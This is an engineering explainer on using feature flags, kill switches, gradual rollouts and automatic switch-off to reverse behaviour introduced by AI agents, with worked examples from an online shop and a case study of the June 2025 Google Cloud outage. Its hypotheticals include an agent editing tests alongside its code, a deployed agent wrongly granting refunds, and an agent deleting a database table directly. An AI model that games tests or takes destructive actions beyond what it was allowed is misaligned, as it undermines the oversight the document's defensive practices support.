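# Feature flags and kill switches for reversing behavior that AI agents introduce

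## What feature flags are and why they matter for changes made by AI agents

A feature flag, or feature toggle, is a named value that software reads while it runs to choose between code paths. An engineer can therefore change what the program does by changing the value, without installing new code. Engineering teams use flags to hide unfinished work, to show a feature to a few users before the rest, to run experiments, and to turn off something that has gone wrong. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Dremann and Williams, 2019) traces the technique's use in continuous delivery (keeping software ready to release at any time) to the photo-sharing site Flickr in 2009. In the paper's survey of practitioners from 38 companies, every respondent used a dedicated tool to create and manage flags.

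The emergency use of feature flags has become more important since AI agents began writing production code. An AI agent here is a language model that does a task by running tools and checking the results. It can write, test and submit a change while a person writes little of the code and sometimes reads little of it.

### One guarded branch

Suppose an online shop is replacing the function that works out delivery prices. In JavaScript, the guard might look like this:

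```
function deliveryPrice(order, user) {
  if (flags.isOn("new-delivery-prices", user, false)) {
    return newDeliveryPrice(order);
  }
  return oldDeliveryPrice(order);
}
```

Each time a customer needs a price, the program evaluates the flag, which means it works out the flag's value for that customer. The value comes from a flag service, the system that stores flag values and rules and distributes them to running software. If the service doesn't respond, the program uses the fallback value, which is the `false` in the guard. When the flag is off, the program runs the old function, called the off path. Because the flag's value can depend on the user, the same machine may run different code for two customers at the same time.

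Whether a flag can reverse a change depends on where its guard is. *Feature Flag*, an entry on Martin Fowler's software-design website, recommends guarding only the entry points through which users reach a new feature. That keeps the number of guards small, and it works as long as nothing else calls the new code. But if the change also edits a function shared with the rest of the program, that edit takes effect whether the flag is on or off. Reviewers have good reason to check an agent's changes for such edits, since an agent working on one feature may also edit neighboring files.

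### Deploying, releasing and getting back

Deploying code puts it on the production machines that serve real users, and releasing it makes its behavior available to them. A feature flag separates these two steps, which otherwise happen together. The new delivery prices can sit on every machine for a week before any customer sees them, until someone decides to release them by changing the flag's value. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) treats this separation as a principle of continuous delivery and calls the dormant code "latent."

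The same separation gives a team an extra way to recover from a faulty change. If the new prices turn out to be wrong for heavy parcels, the team can flip the flag, and the program will use the old function the next time it checks the flag. The team can also redeploy the previous version of the program, which engineers call a rollback, or write a fix and send it through review, testing and deployment like any other change.

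According to GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags*, the company can disable a flag in seconds, while a rollback may take minutes and delay other teams' deployments. A fix has no typical duration because someone has to find the cause first.

A rollback removes everything that went out in the same deployment, including changes that worked, while turning off a flag removes only the behavior behind it. Only a fix gives customers new prices that work, so a team that turns off a flag usually still has to write a fix afterward. A flag also helps only if someone added it before the problem began and the code still runs correctly with the flag off. A rollback needs only a working previous version, so it is the natural choice for changes that nobody thought to put behind a flag.

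### Kinds of flag, and how long each should live

Teams use feature flags for quite different purposes, and the purpose determines how long a flag is meant to last. Hodgson and *Feature Toggles*, a page from the software architecture guidance project arc42, give similar lifetimes for most kinds of flag but differ on one.

| Kind | What it decides | Lifetime in Hodgson | Lifetime in arc42 |
|---|---|---|---|
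| Release flag | Whether users see new or unfinished work | A week or two, sometimes longer for product reasons | Days to weeks |
| Experiment flag | Which variant each user gets in a comparison | Hours to weeks | Weeks |
| Permission flag | Which users may have a feature, such as paying customers | Up to several years | Long-lived |
| Kill switch | Whether a behavior keeps running when there is trouble | Almost indefinite, for a small number | Hours to days |

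The disagreement over kill switches is partly about scope. Both sources class them as "ops toggles," a broader group of flags for the people who keep a system running. Hodgson expects teams to remove most ops toggles once a new feature has proved reliable under load, but to keep a few key controls permanently. He describes an online retailer that kept flags for switching off non-critical parts of its purchasing pages just before a high-demand product launch. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues count all ops toggles as long-lived. For the purpose of reversal, a kill switch is a flag that a team deliberately keeps so that it can turn a behavior off quickly, and the team should keep it for as long as it might want to do so.

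To create a release flag, a developer names it, writes the guard and picks the fallback value. For a new feature, the cautious fallback is the value that leads to the off path. The code then deploys with the flag off. At GitHub, the people building the feature turn it on for themselves, then for all staff, and then for outside users, often by percentage (a gradual rollout). The company runs its automated tests in two builds, one with all flags off by default and one with all flags on, so that both paths get some testing. Its flag tool also records who changed each flag and when, and which team owns it.

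The last step is to remove the flag. GitHub's engineers delete the guard, the dead code and the old tests after a feature has been out for a few days or weeks, and arc42 suggests setting a reminder for this on the day the flag is created. A flag that stays in the code after its decision is settled is a stale flag, and stale flags add up to flag debt, the burden and risk of flags that have outlived their purpose. But deleting the off path also removes the quick way to reverse the feature, so a fault that surfaces a month later requires a rollback or a fix. When a risky feature reaches all users, its team must therefore choose between deleting the release flag and deliberately keeping it as a kill switch, which means continuing to test the off path.

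### Two kinds of agent-introduced behavior

New production behavior can come from code that an agent wrote or from a change to the model, prompt or tools of an agent that already serves users.

Agent-written code is the simpler case, because a flag works the same way whoever wrote the code behind it, and turning the flag off brings back whatever ran before. The large number of changes is harder to handle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors in its API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. A team would hardly want 800 new flags, so it has to decide which fixes can share a flag and which are safe enough to ship without one. GitHub's rule is to put "any potentially risky change" behind a flag, which leaves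 the engineer to judge the risk.

A deployed agent's behavior can change even when the application's code does not. The same shop might run a customer-service agent with a model, a prompt (its written instructions) and tools for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The shop moves the agent to a newer model, and it begins granting refunds that the older one refused. If the model's name is stored in a configuration store outside the program, rolling back the program does not restore the older model. A flag can still help if it switches the model, prompt and tools together, selecting the new set when on and the earlier set when off.

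Companies that sell feature flag services now also sell controls for AI agents. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* describes a product for changing an agent's model or behavior without redeploying the application. LaunchDarkly claims that these changes spread in under 200 milliseconds.

Turning the flag off restores the earlier behavior less exactly here than in the delivery-price example. The old pricing function always returns the same price for the same order, but an earlier model and prompt restore only the earlier range of answers, and any single answer may still differ. If the shop can no longer get the earlier model, turning the flag off can't restore the earlier behavior at all.

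A kill switch in the feature-flag sense turns off one behavior and leaves the model and the agent running, but in 2026 "AI kill switch" usually means a way to stop the agent itself. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* defines it as a mechanism that shuts an agent down before it can do more damage. The business-software company ServiceNow offers one to "pause, redirect, or stop any agent," as Fortune (2026) reported, and MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch that can stop anything from one request to a whole tenant (one customer's share of a system). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It was still in committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill also mentions milder measures that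 are closer to a feature flag, such as disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version.

### Why agents raise the stakes

At some companies, agents already write most of the code. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google gave the 75% figure in April 2026 and that all of this code is subject to engineers' approval. Both companies sell AI models, and their percentages may include suggestions that a person accepted line by line.

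Nobody has measured the share of code changes that involve AI across the whole industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it merges into the main code. By the end of the study period, 17% of the pull requests carried traceable signs of AI use. This is probably an undercount, because AI help may leave no trace.

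Human review has not grown at the same pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold from early 2025 levels, while the number of reviewers had grown 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review made up for much of this decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

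This was a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and He and colleagues regard their productivity estimates as an upper bound. But *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also found the bottleneck in a study of 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. UA.News' *AI zwiększyła ilość kodu, lecz nie wydań oprogramowania*, a Polish-language summary of the study, reports that the average time from submission to merging rose by 49%. This matters when choosing how to reverse a change, because a fix normally waits in the same queue as other changes unless the team prioritizes it.

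Two studies of pull request reviews do not establish that agents' code mostly goes unread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular repositories, but a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits* found that AI pull requests typically got human review less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. A small number of very prolific contributors may account for much of the gap.

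Evidence on whether agents' code breaks more often is mixed. Google Cloud (2025), summarizing that year's DORA survey of software teams, reports that AI adoption is still associated with less stable delivery. But Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai said that in the four weeks after the company launched Argon, an AI system its engineers use for coding, they submitted 30% more changes and rolled back a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, which reported his remark, notes that one cannot tell from these figures how much of this was due to AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, though this measure misses outages and defects that take a long time to appear.

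Flags would be useful even if agents were no worse at programming than people, however. In that same company, each developer's count of reversals still rose about 1.4-fold while total output rose 1.8-fold. When there are far more changes, people can have more of them to undo even if the failure rate holds steady or falls, and fewer people can have read the code involved. Automated review catches only some of the failures. Anthropic ran its Claude reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, while the rest would still have reached production.

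## Gradual rollout and automatic switch-off

The shop might start a gradual rollout of the new delivery prices with 1% of customers, using software that turns the flag off if error counts rise. This limits the damage from severe faults very well but does surprisingly little about slight ones.

### How a percentage picks out users

Nobody draws up a list of the chosen 1%. The program works out each customer's group from the customer's identifier, by a method that Spotify's *What is a Bucket Hashing?* explains. It joins the identifier to a text that is unique to the flag, usually the flag's name. It then runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but never changes for the same text. The remainder after dividing by 1,000 is the customer's bucket, and the program compares it with a threshold:

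```
function inRollout(flagName, userId, percent) {
  const bucket = hash(flagName + ":" + userId) % 1000;  // 0 to 999
  return bucket < percent * 10;
}
```

At 5%, customers in buckets 0 to 49 get the new prices, and at 20%, customers in buckets 0 to 199 do. A customer in bucket 37 is in both groups. Raising the percentage moves the threshold but doesn't change any customer's bucket, so everyone who has the feature keeps it as the rollout grows.

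Lowering the percentage removes customers in the reverse of the order they were added. According to Unleash's *Stickiness*, a rollout that goes from 25% to zero and back to 25% returns to the same people. So after a failed release, the customers who encountered the bug first are also the first to get the repaired version, unless the team reshuffles everyone by changing the text in the hash. Optimizely's *How bucketing works*, however, warns that lowering and then raising the traffic of a running experiment may move some users to a different variation.

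Including the flag's name gives each flag its own sample. Without it, the customers in the lowest buckets would get every risky change first. The scheme also needs a stable identifier. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* notes that if the program doesn't supply one, the same user can get different values on different requests. Our customer might then see two delivery prices in one checkout.

### Estimating the harm

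A simple product estimates the damage from a faulty feature:

extra failures = request rate × share exposed × added failure rate × time until off

Suppose the shop calculates 1,000 delivery prices a minute, the new function fails on an extra 20% of requests, and the flag is switched off ten minutes after the failures start. If all requests use the new function, it causes 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 10 = 2,000 extra failures. If only 1% of requests use it, it causes 20.

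Google's *Canarying Releases* applies the same proportionality to canaries, which are trial deployments of a new version to a small part of production. A version that fails 20% of its requests adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate if it serves 5% of traffic. But even 5% may be too much. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, gives the example of a food-ordering system with 1,000 orders a minute, where a bad version at 5% could affect 150 customers in three minutes.

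The formula assumes steady traffic and counts every failure as equally bad. It also treats the time until switch-off as independent of the rollout's size, although a smaller rollout produces evidence more slowly.

### What a 1% rollout can detect

Say that 1% of price requests fail anyway, and the team wants to know whether the new function fails more often. For a comparison of two equal groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise, the standard approximation for the number of requests in each group is:

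n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. A 1% rollout at this shop yields ten requests a minute, which leads to these waiting times:

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Requests needed per group | Wait at 1% exposure | Wait at 10% | Wait at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | about 42,700 | 3 days | 7 hours | 85 minutes |
| 2% | about 2,300 | 4 hours | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |
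| 21% | a few dozen | about 4 minutes | under half a minute | seconds |

The real waits would be somewhat longer, because the formula treats requests as independent and one customer may make several.

The number of requests needed to detect a fault doesn't depend on the share. A rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.2% therefore causes about 85 extra failures before anyone can detect it (42,700 × 0.002), whether that takes three days at a 1% share or 85 minutes at 50%. A small share does reduce the harm during delays of fixed length, such as the time an engineer takes to answer an alert or the time a flag change takes to reach the machines. With the 20-point fault, about seven failures occur before detection at any share. If switching off then takes another ten minutes, 20 more failures occur at a 1% share and 1,000 more at 50%.

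A simulation at Uber supports the same conclusion. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019) tested four schedules that raised a flag's rollout percentage at different speeds, using synthetic data with an injected fault. The average loss before detection hardly differed, ranging from 132 to 137 on the paper's measure.

A 1% rollout stage mainly catches severe problems. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, it can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, but not a subtle change.

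A gradual rollout also misses rare harms. A fault that strikes one request in 100,000 would occur about once a week at 1% exposure and 14 times a day at full exposure. Harms that develop slowly can be missed too. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault at Microsoft's Azure cloud service that the paper's system detected more than 32 hours after deployment. Other faults appear only under heavy load. A database query that is harmless for 1% of customers may overwhelm the database when everyone triggers it. And if the new function returns a delivery price that is too low, the request still succeeds, so the error count doesn't rise.

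### Switching off on a metric

An automatic switch-off needs a metric, a comparison group, a threshold, a waiting period and an action. For most services, Google recommends metrics close to what users notice, such as failed requests and response times, and suggests using no more than about a dozen. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users. The shop should also add a metric that would change if prices were wrong, such as the average delivery charge per order.

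Averages can hide problems that affect only some users, though. At Netflix, the average delay between pressing play and the start of a film may stay the same while the longest delays get longer, and those fall on viewers whose connections are already slow. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) therefore compares whole distributions instead of averages.

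The comparison group should be customers who have the flag off at the same time. Comparing this hour with the previous one mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of the time of day. Zhao and colleagues make the two groups equal in size, so a 1% rollout uses another 1% of users as its control and leaves the other 98% out of the analysis. The program must also record the flag's value with each error. Otherwise the team sees only the overall failure rate, where a 20% failure rate on 5% of traffic appears as 1%.

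The threshold sets how much worse the flagged group may get, and the waiting period sets how much data is collected before the rule acts. The waiting period can be different for rolling back and for moving forward. At CloudKitchens, the company where Dauginis and Chen work, the system rolls back soon after a check fails but waits longer before it expands the rollout. The data should also come only from the trial. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour, which can fail because of errors that happened before the canary began.

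CloudKitchens at first rolled back whenever any check failed, and unreliable metrics caused many needless rollbacks. Dauginis and Chen describe the system that replaced this one, which sorts checks by how much engineers trust them. A failed "critical" check triggers an immediate rollback, a failed "warn" check pages an engineer, and a failed "debug" check only leaves a record. A check that performs well at one level can move up to the next.

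When the flag controls a deployed agent's behavior, the team should also freeze the version being tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that propose changes to their own configuration, argues that a candidate version must not alter itself during its trial, because it would then differ from the version that passed the earlier tests. The paper also calls for an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop.

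### False alarms from repeated checking

An ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only when it is run once. An automatic rule may run every minute, and each check of the growing data is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. With a 5% test and ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues saw Netflix developers repeatedly run tests designed for a single use, hoping to catch problems early.

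Sequential tests avoid the problem. Lindon and colleagues use a test that puts an uncertainty band around the difference between the two groups, wide enough to remain valid throughout the trial. The band narrows as data arrives, and the rule raises an alarm when the band excludes zero. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, however often the rule runs.

This protection requires more data. According to the approximation in Zhao and colleagues, a sequential test tuned to the rise from 1% to 1.2% needs about 68,600 requests per group for an 80% chance of detection, compared with 42,700 for the one-time test. Collecting 68,600 requests takes nearly five days at 1% exposure. For large faults, faster detection easily makes up for this. In two Netflix trials of new app versions, the sequential test found a rise in start-up delay after about 65 seconds and a bug that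 stopped playback after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two selected successes at a company with enormous traffic, and Lindon and colleagues warn that detection takes longer for metrics with little data, such as playback on a rarely used device.

### Finding the guilty change among many

If a team turns on one flag for more customers and errors rise among those who have it, that flag is the likely cause. When agents produce many changes, a team may be expanding dozens of flags on the same day, which makes the cause harder to identify. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, but a team with that much output could hardly do so.

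When each flag hashes customers separately, those with the new prices are as likely as anyone else to have the new search page, so a fault in search affects both pricing groups equally and doesn't distort the pricing comparison. A fault that occurs only when both features are on is harder to find. With each flag at 1%, only one customer in 10,000 has both, so the fault may stay hidden until both rollouts are large. Comparing groups can also miss faults in shared parts of the system. If the new pricing code slows a database that everyone uses, it affects both groups, and the difference between them may vanish. The rule should therefore also include an absolute limit, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service.

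Switching features off based on metrics alone also causes false alarms. If 100 working features roll out, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of disabling at least one is about 63%.

Deployments that aren't behind flags lack these random groups, so Azure has to infer what caused a fault. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day when Li, Cheng and colleagues described Gandalf, the system that monitors them. Gandalf counts each fault as a vote for components that changed on the same machine before it and against those that changed afterward, giving more weight to recent changes. It then checks whether the faulty machines are mostly ones that received the suspect component. Over eight months, its decisions to stop updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines were right 92.4% of the time, and it caught 155 critical failures early.

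Even so, Li and colleagues report a case in which Gandalf traced faults to the wrong change. One update deleted an important folder, but the faults began only when a customer's operating-system update tried to use that folder. Gandalf traced them to the operating-system update.

### Measured results

Nobody seems to have published a controlled measurement of automatic flag switch-off on live traffic. The closest is another test by Zhao and colleagues, who replayed seven days of data from one real Uber rollout that had caused no harm. For each schedule, they ran 200 trials with the original data and 200 with the metric worsened by about 5% on average for users with the feature on. Checking every hour, the system raised false alarms in 1% to 1.5% of the trials with the original data and detected the problem in 97% to 99% of the trials with the worsened metric. Detection took 44 to 58 hours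 on average, and 12% to 22% of the trials with the worsened metric exceeded the loss that the team had set as tolerable. Uber has since described a production system that uses a sequential test on each metric to initiate rollbacks.

The evidence from live systems is about new software versions rather than flags. Dauginis and Chen say that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases at CloudKitchens in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, while canary releases grew by 28%. They present canaries as a safeguard for AI-written code, though they had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimated that canaries could prevent a quarter of its incidents. Each company produced its own figures.

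The evidence on flags themselves is mostly vendors' claims. Casalboni (2026), in *How can feature flags act as kill switches*, recommends that teams using Unleash set an error or delay threshold before releasing AI-generated code, so that the platform can disable the code without waiting for an engineer. Moore (2026), in *How to automate runtime control*, describes a similar LaunchDarkly feature. Neither gives detection times or false-alarm rates. In *Introducing Flagship* (2026), Cloudflare imagines an agent that raises or disables its own flag within limits set by people, but also reports no results.

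### Deciding before the evidence is in

A team often has to decide whether to switch off a feature while the data is still unclear. Waiting brings better evidence, but any failures continue in the meantime. Switching the feature off stops them, but if it was sound, the team loses its benefit for a while and spends hours looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the feature is at fault. Let H be the harm that a faulty feature would do during the wait, and C the cost of disabling a sound one. Switching off now is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

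p > C / (C + H)

If better evidence about the same 20-point fault is 30 minutes away, waiting at 1% exposure risks 60 failed orders. If a needless switch-off is as bad as 40 failed orders, the team should switch off once p passes 40%. At full exposure, waiting risks 6,000 failed orders. Disabling a sound feature is also worse at full exposure because more customers lose it, but even if it is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 6%. The same level of suspicion can therefore justify watching for another half hour at 1% exposure but switching off immediately at 100%. Harm that nobody can reverse, such as corrupted customer records, should count for more in H, which lowers the threshold further.

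The probability p is the chance that an alarm reflects a real fault, which is different from the test's confidence level. Suppose 5% of rollouts contain a real fault, and the test catches 80% of those but also raises an alarm on 5% of sound rollouts. Among 1,000 rollouts, it would raise 40 correct alarms and about 48 false ones, so p would be a little less than half. That is still high enough to justify switching off in both examples above.

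Similar reasoning can set the pace of the rollout. In *Balancing Risk and Reward*, Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) give each release a fixed budget of harm and choose the next rollout percentage so that the release is unlikely to use up what remains.

All of this assumes that the off path works. Moore lists a stable, tested fallback among the conditions for a reliable kill switch. If the old pricing function has broken, switching back to it replaces one failure with another, and an automatic rule may switch back before anyone checks. This is unlikely early in a rollout, because 99% of customers still use the old function and would have exposed a fault. Once the flag reaches 100%, nobody uses the old function, so the team's evidence that it works gradually becomes outdated.

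## What switching a flag off does not undo

Turning a flag off changes which code runs next. It doesn't undo what the new code has already done, or any changes the flag doesn't control. Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's checkout, and the team turns the new version off after 20 minutes. The next customer gets the old checkout, but the database still holds 20 minutes of orders from the new one, and the confirmation emails are already in customers' inboxes.

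### Effects that remain

How much the shop can take back depends largely on who holds the result. It can correct records in its own database if it can find them. It can't recall an email, but it can send a correction. It can refund a mistaken payment, but the refund is a separate transaction, and the customer may wait several days for the money. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital still held unwanted stock positions after its faulty orders had stopped.

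A cache, which stores answers so that the program needn't work them out again, can keep the new behavior visible after the flag is off. If the new pricing function's answers stay in the cache for an hour, customers may see wrong delivery prices for up to an hour after the switch-off, because the program returns those answers instead of running the old function. The team can clear the cache, or store each answer under a key that includes the flag's value so that the program doesn't return the new function's answers once the flag is off. In AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), the backend engineer Sachin Gupta describes how a cache in front of a language model may likewise return a response to the old prompt after the flag has changed.

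Queued jobs are harder to deal with. A checkout usually leaves slow tasks, such as booking a courier, in a queue for a separate program called a worker. Jobs from the new checkout stay in the queue after the flag is switched off, and requests that read the flag just before it changed may add a few more. A worker that also checks the flag may pass a job in the new format to old code that can't handle it, while one that doesn't check keeps carrying out the new checkout's instructions. Someone has to pause the worker and decide whether to delete the jobs, convert them or let them run.

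Once the courier has accepted a booking, only another call to its service can cancel it. Engineers call this a compensating action, a new operation that offsets an earlier one. It works only if the courier's service offers cancellation and the new code saved the booking number.

A deployed agent may also have a memory that persists between conversations. Suppose the newer version of the shop's customer-service agent saved a note that a certain customer always qualifies for refunds. After the team switches back to the earlier model and prompt, that model will still get the note in its input. To restore the earlier behavior, the team has to remove such notes or keep a separate memory for each version.

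### Twenty minutes of orders in a new format

Suppose the shop takes 120 orders a minute, and the new checkout is on for half of its customers from 2:00 to 2:20 p.m. The old checkout saves each order's total in dollars. The agent's version saves it in cents, under the same name:

```
{ "order": 5001, "total": 24.99 }   // old checkout
{ "order": 5002, "total": 2499 }    // new checkout
```

Over the 20 minutes, the new checkout saved this many orders in cents:

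120 × 0.5 × 20 = 1,200 records

All of them need repair, including those that went through without an error, which an alarm based on failed requests would not have counted.

The off path can read these records because the total is still a number, but it treats 2499 as dollars. A month-end invoicing program would bill $2,499 for a $24.99 order, perhaps weeks after the team turned the flag off. If the agent had saved the total as text, such as "24.99 USD", the old code would probably have failed, and someone would have noticed sooner. The safest design would have kept `total` in dollars and put the cents in a new field, which the old code would ignore.

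The repair might go like this:

1. Pause the programs that use order totals, such as invoicing and exports to the accounts.
2. Find the 1,200 orders. The time alone isn't enough, because half of the 2,400 orders from those 20 minutes are in the old format. If the checkout saved the flag's value with each order, a search will find them. If not, the team can recalculate each customer's rollout bucket, which doesn't change, and compare each total with the prices of the items.
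3. Copy the records, in case the repair itself goes wrong.
4. Run a script that divides each total by 100 and marks the order as repaired in the same write. Without the mark, a script that stops halfway and starts again would divide some totals twice.
5. Check that the script changed 1,200 orders and that every total now matches its items.
6. Correct any invoices, reports or accounting entries that already contain the wrong totals.
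7. Restart the paused programs.

Restoring the database to its state at 2:00 would do more damage, though it looks simpler. If the team did this at 3:00, it would lose all 7,200 orders from the past hour, including 6,000 that were correct. Customers would still have paid for the lost orders.

The shop could have avoided most of this work by first updating every program that reads orders to understand both formats, and only then turning on the flag for writing the new one. Those programs need a way to tell the two formats apart, such as a version number in each record.

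### What the guard covers

Switching a flag off avoids a hotfix only if the fault lies in code that the flag guards. Some vendors describe switching off as if it removed a feature completely. Valentinyi-Harmath, in *Vibe Coding Best Practices*, a post for the flag vendor ConfigCat, promises "no hotfix, no emergency deploy, no rollback drill." In the same post's example of AI-written code becoming entangled with the rest of a program, a new data-processing step calls a function that the billing module also uses, and payments go wrong three weeks later when someone works on billing.

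In the shop's case, the agent's change might look like this:

```
import { roundMoney } from "./money.js";     // agent edited roundMoney
import { format } from "currency-library";   // agent upgraded 2.0 to 3.0
const rates = loadRates("rates.json");       // agent added; runs at startup

function checkout(order, user) {
  if (flags.isOn("new-checkout", user, false)) {
    return newCheckout(order, rates);
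  }
  return oldCheckout(order);
}
```

The flag controls only the call to `newCheckout`. If the old checkout also uses `roundMoney`, it gets the edited version. Both paths also normally load the same copy of the upgraded library. If `rates.json` is missing, the program may crash as it starts, before it evaluates any flag.

Switching the flag off does not reverse changes to a database's structure either. If the agent renamed a column, the old checkout code will query a name that no longer exists. Replit, whose platform lets people build applications by describing them to an agent, warns users that some database changes break compatibility with existing application code.

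A reviewer can look for such changes by checking whether each edited line outside the new feature's own files runs when the flag is off. Shared functions, lists of library versions, startup code and database changes deserve the most attention. The reviewer should also find everything that calls an edited function.

A code-coverage tool, which records the lines that run during a test, can find some of the agent's changes that still run when the flag is off. The team runs the tests with the flag off and compares the recorded lines with the lines the agent changed. Any line on both lists, apart from the flag check itself, runs even though the feature is off. The tool misses changed lines that no test reaches.

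GitHub's practice of testing a build with all flags off helps here, but an agent may have edited the tests along with the code. Running the previous release's tests against the new build is safer. The team can also send the same recorded requests to the previous release and to the new build with the flag off, using test versions of the payment and courier services. If the responses or database writes differ in more than details such as timestamps, something outside the guard has changed.

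When the feature needs a change to shared code, the agent can submit that change as a separate pull request, and the team can deploy it first. The team can then roll it back without removing other work.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

A missing flag contributed to one of the largest cloud outages of 2025, and turning off the faulty code ended only part of the outage. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces, describes the fault in detail. The report does not mention AI-written code, but a person or an AI agent could have made the same mistake.

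Requests to Google Cloud pass through a system called Service Control, which checks whether each customer has permission and is within its quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. Google copies changes to those rules around the world within seconds.

On May 29, Google added a quota check to Service Control and deployed it region by region. The fault didn't appear during the deployment because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one in those days. The code had no feature flag, but it did have a "red button," a separate control for turning off that part of the policy checks.

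At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. The new check tried to use a value that wasn't there and had no code to handle the error, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again. This happened in every region.

The table combines the incident report with the status updates in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which put the start at 10:49.

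| Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | Its rollout was complete, and smaller regions began to recover |
| About 2 hours | All regions except us-central1 were working again |
| 3 hours | The main incident ended |
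| 6 hours 21 minutes | The data-processing service Dataflow had cleared its backlog |
| 7 hours 29 minutes | The last product, Vertex AI Online Prediction, recovered |

The main incident continued for more than two hours after the red button had reached every region. In us-central1, one of the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed to read. The copies lacked randomized exponential backoff, which spreads out retries by making each program wait a random and increasingly long time before trying again. Google's engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some of the traffic to other databases. Hochstein (2025) points out in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* that a system behaves differently during recovery and that engineers can rarely test it in that state.

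The Google Cloud outage also affected other companies. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to the company's services. Ventrata had trouble with checkout orders and payments, and warned that some transactions might not be completing. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud.

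Google says a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, a test copy of the system. The red button could turn the new check off, but the check was active everywhere from the day it was deployed. A release flag would have started off, and Google would have turned it on region by region, beginning with internal projects.

Hochstein doubts that this would have been enough, and asks how staging would have revealed a fault that production didn't reveal for two weeks. The doubt seems justified, because a flag would have helped only if somebody had tested a policy with blank fields while few projects used the new check, or if the flag had still been off in most places when the policy that triggered the outage arrived on June 12.

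In another analysis of the outage, Congdon (2025) notes that some changes are hard to put behind a flag, such as those that need a restart or are part of a large code reorganization. He thinks the change involved in this outage was probably not one of them, since the red button could turn it off. He calls kill switches "necessary but not sufficient." Google promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to let requests through when a quota check fails. It also promised to distribute policy data gradually, which Congdon considers the most important fix.

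### Actions that pass through no flag

The flags discussed so far guard code inside an application. An agent that connects directly to the database and deletes a table bypasses that code, so turning off every flag in the shop's checkout would make no difference.

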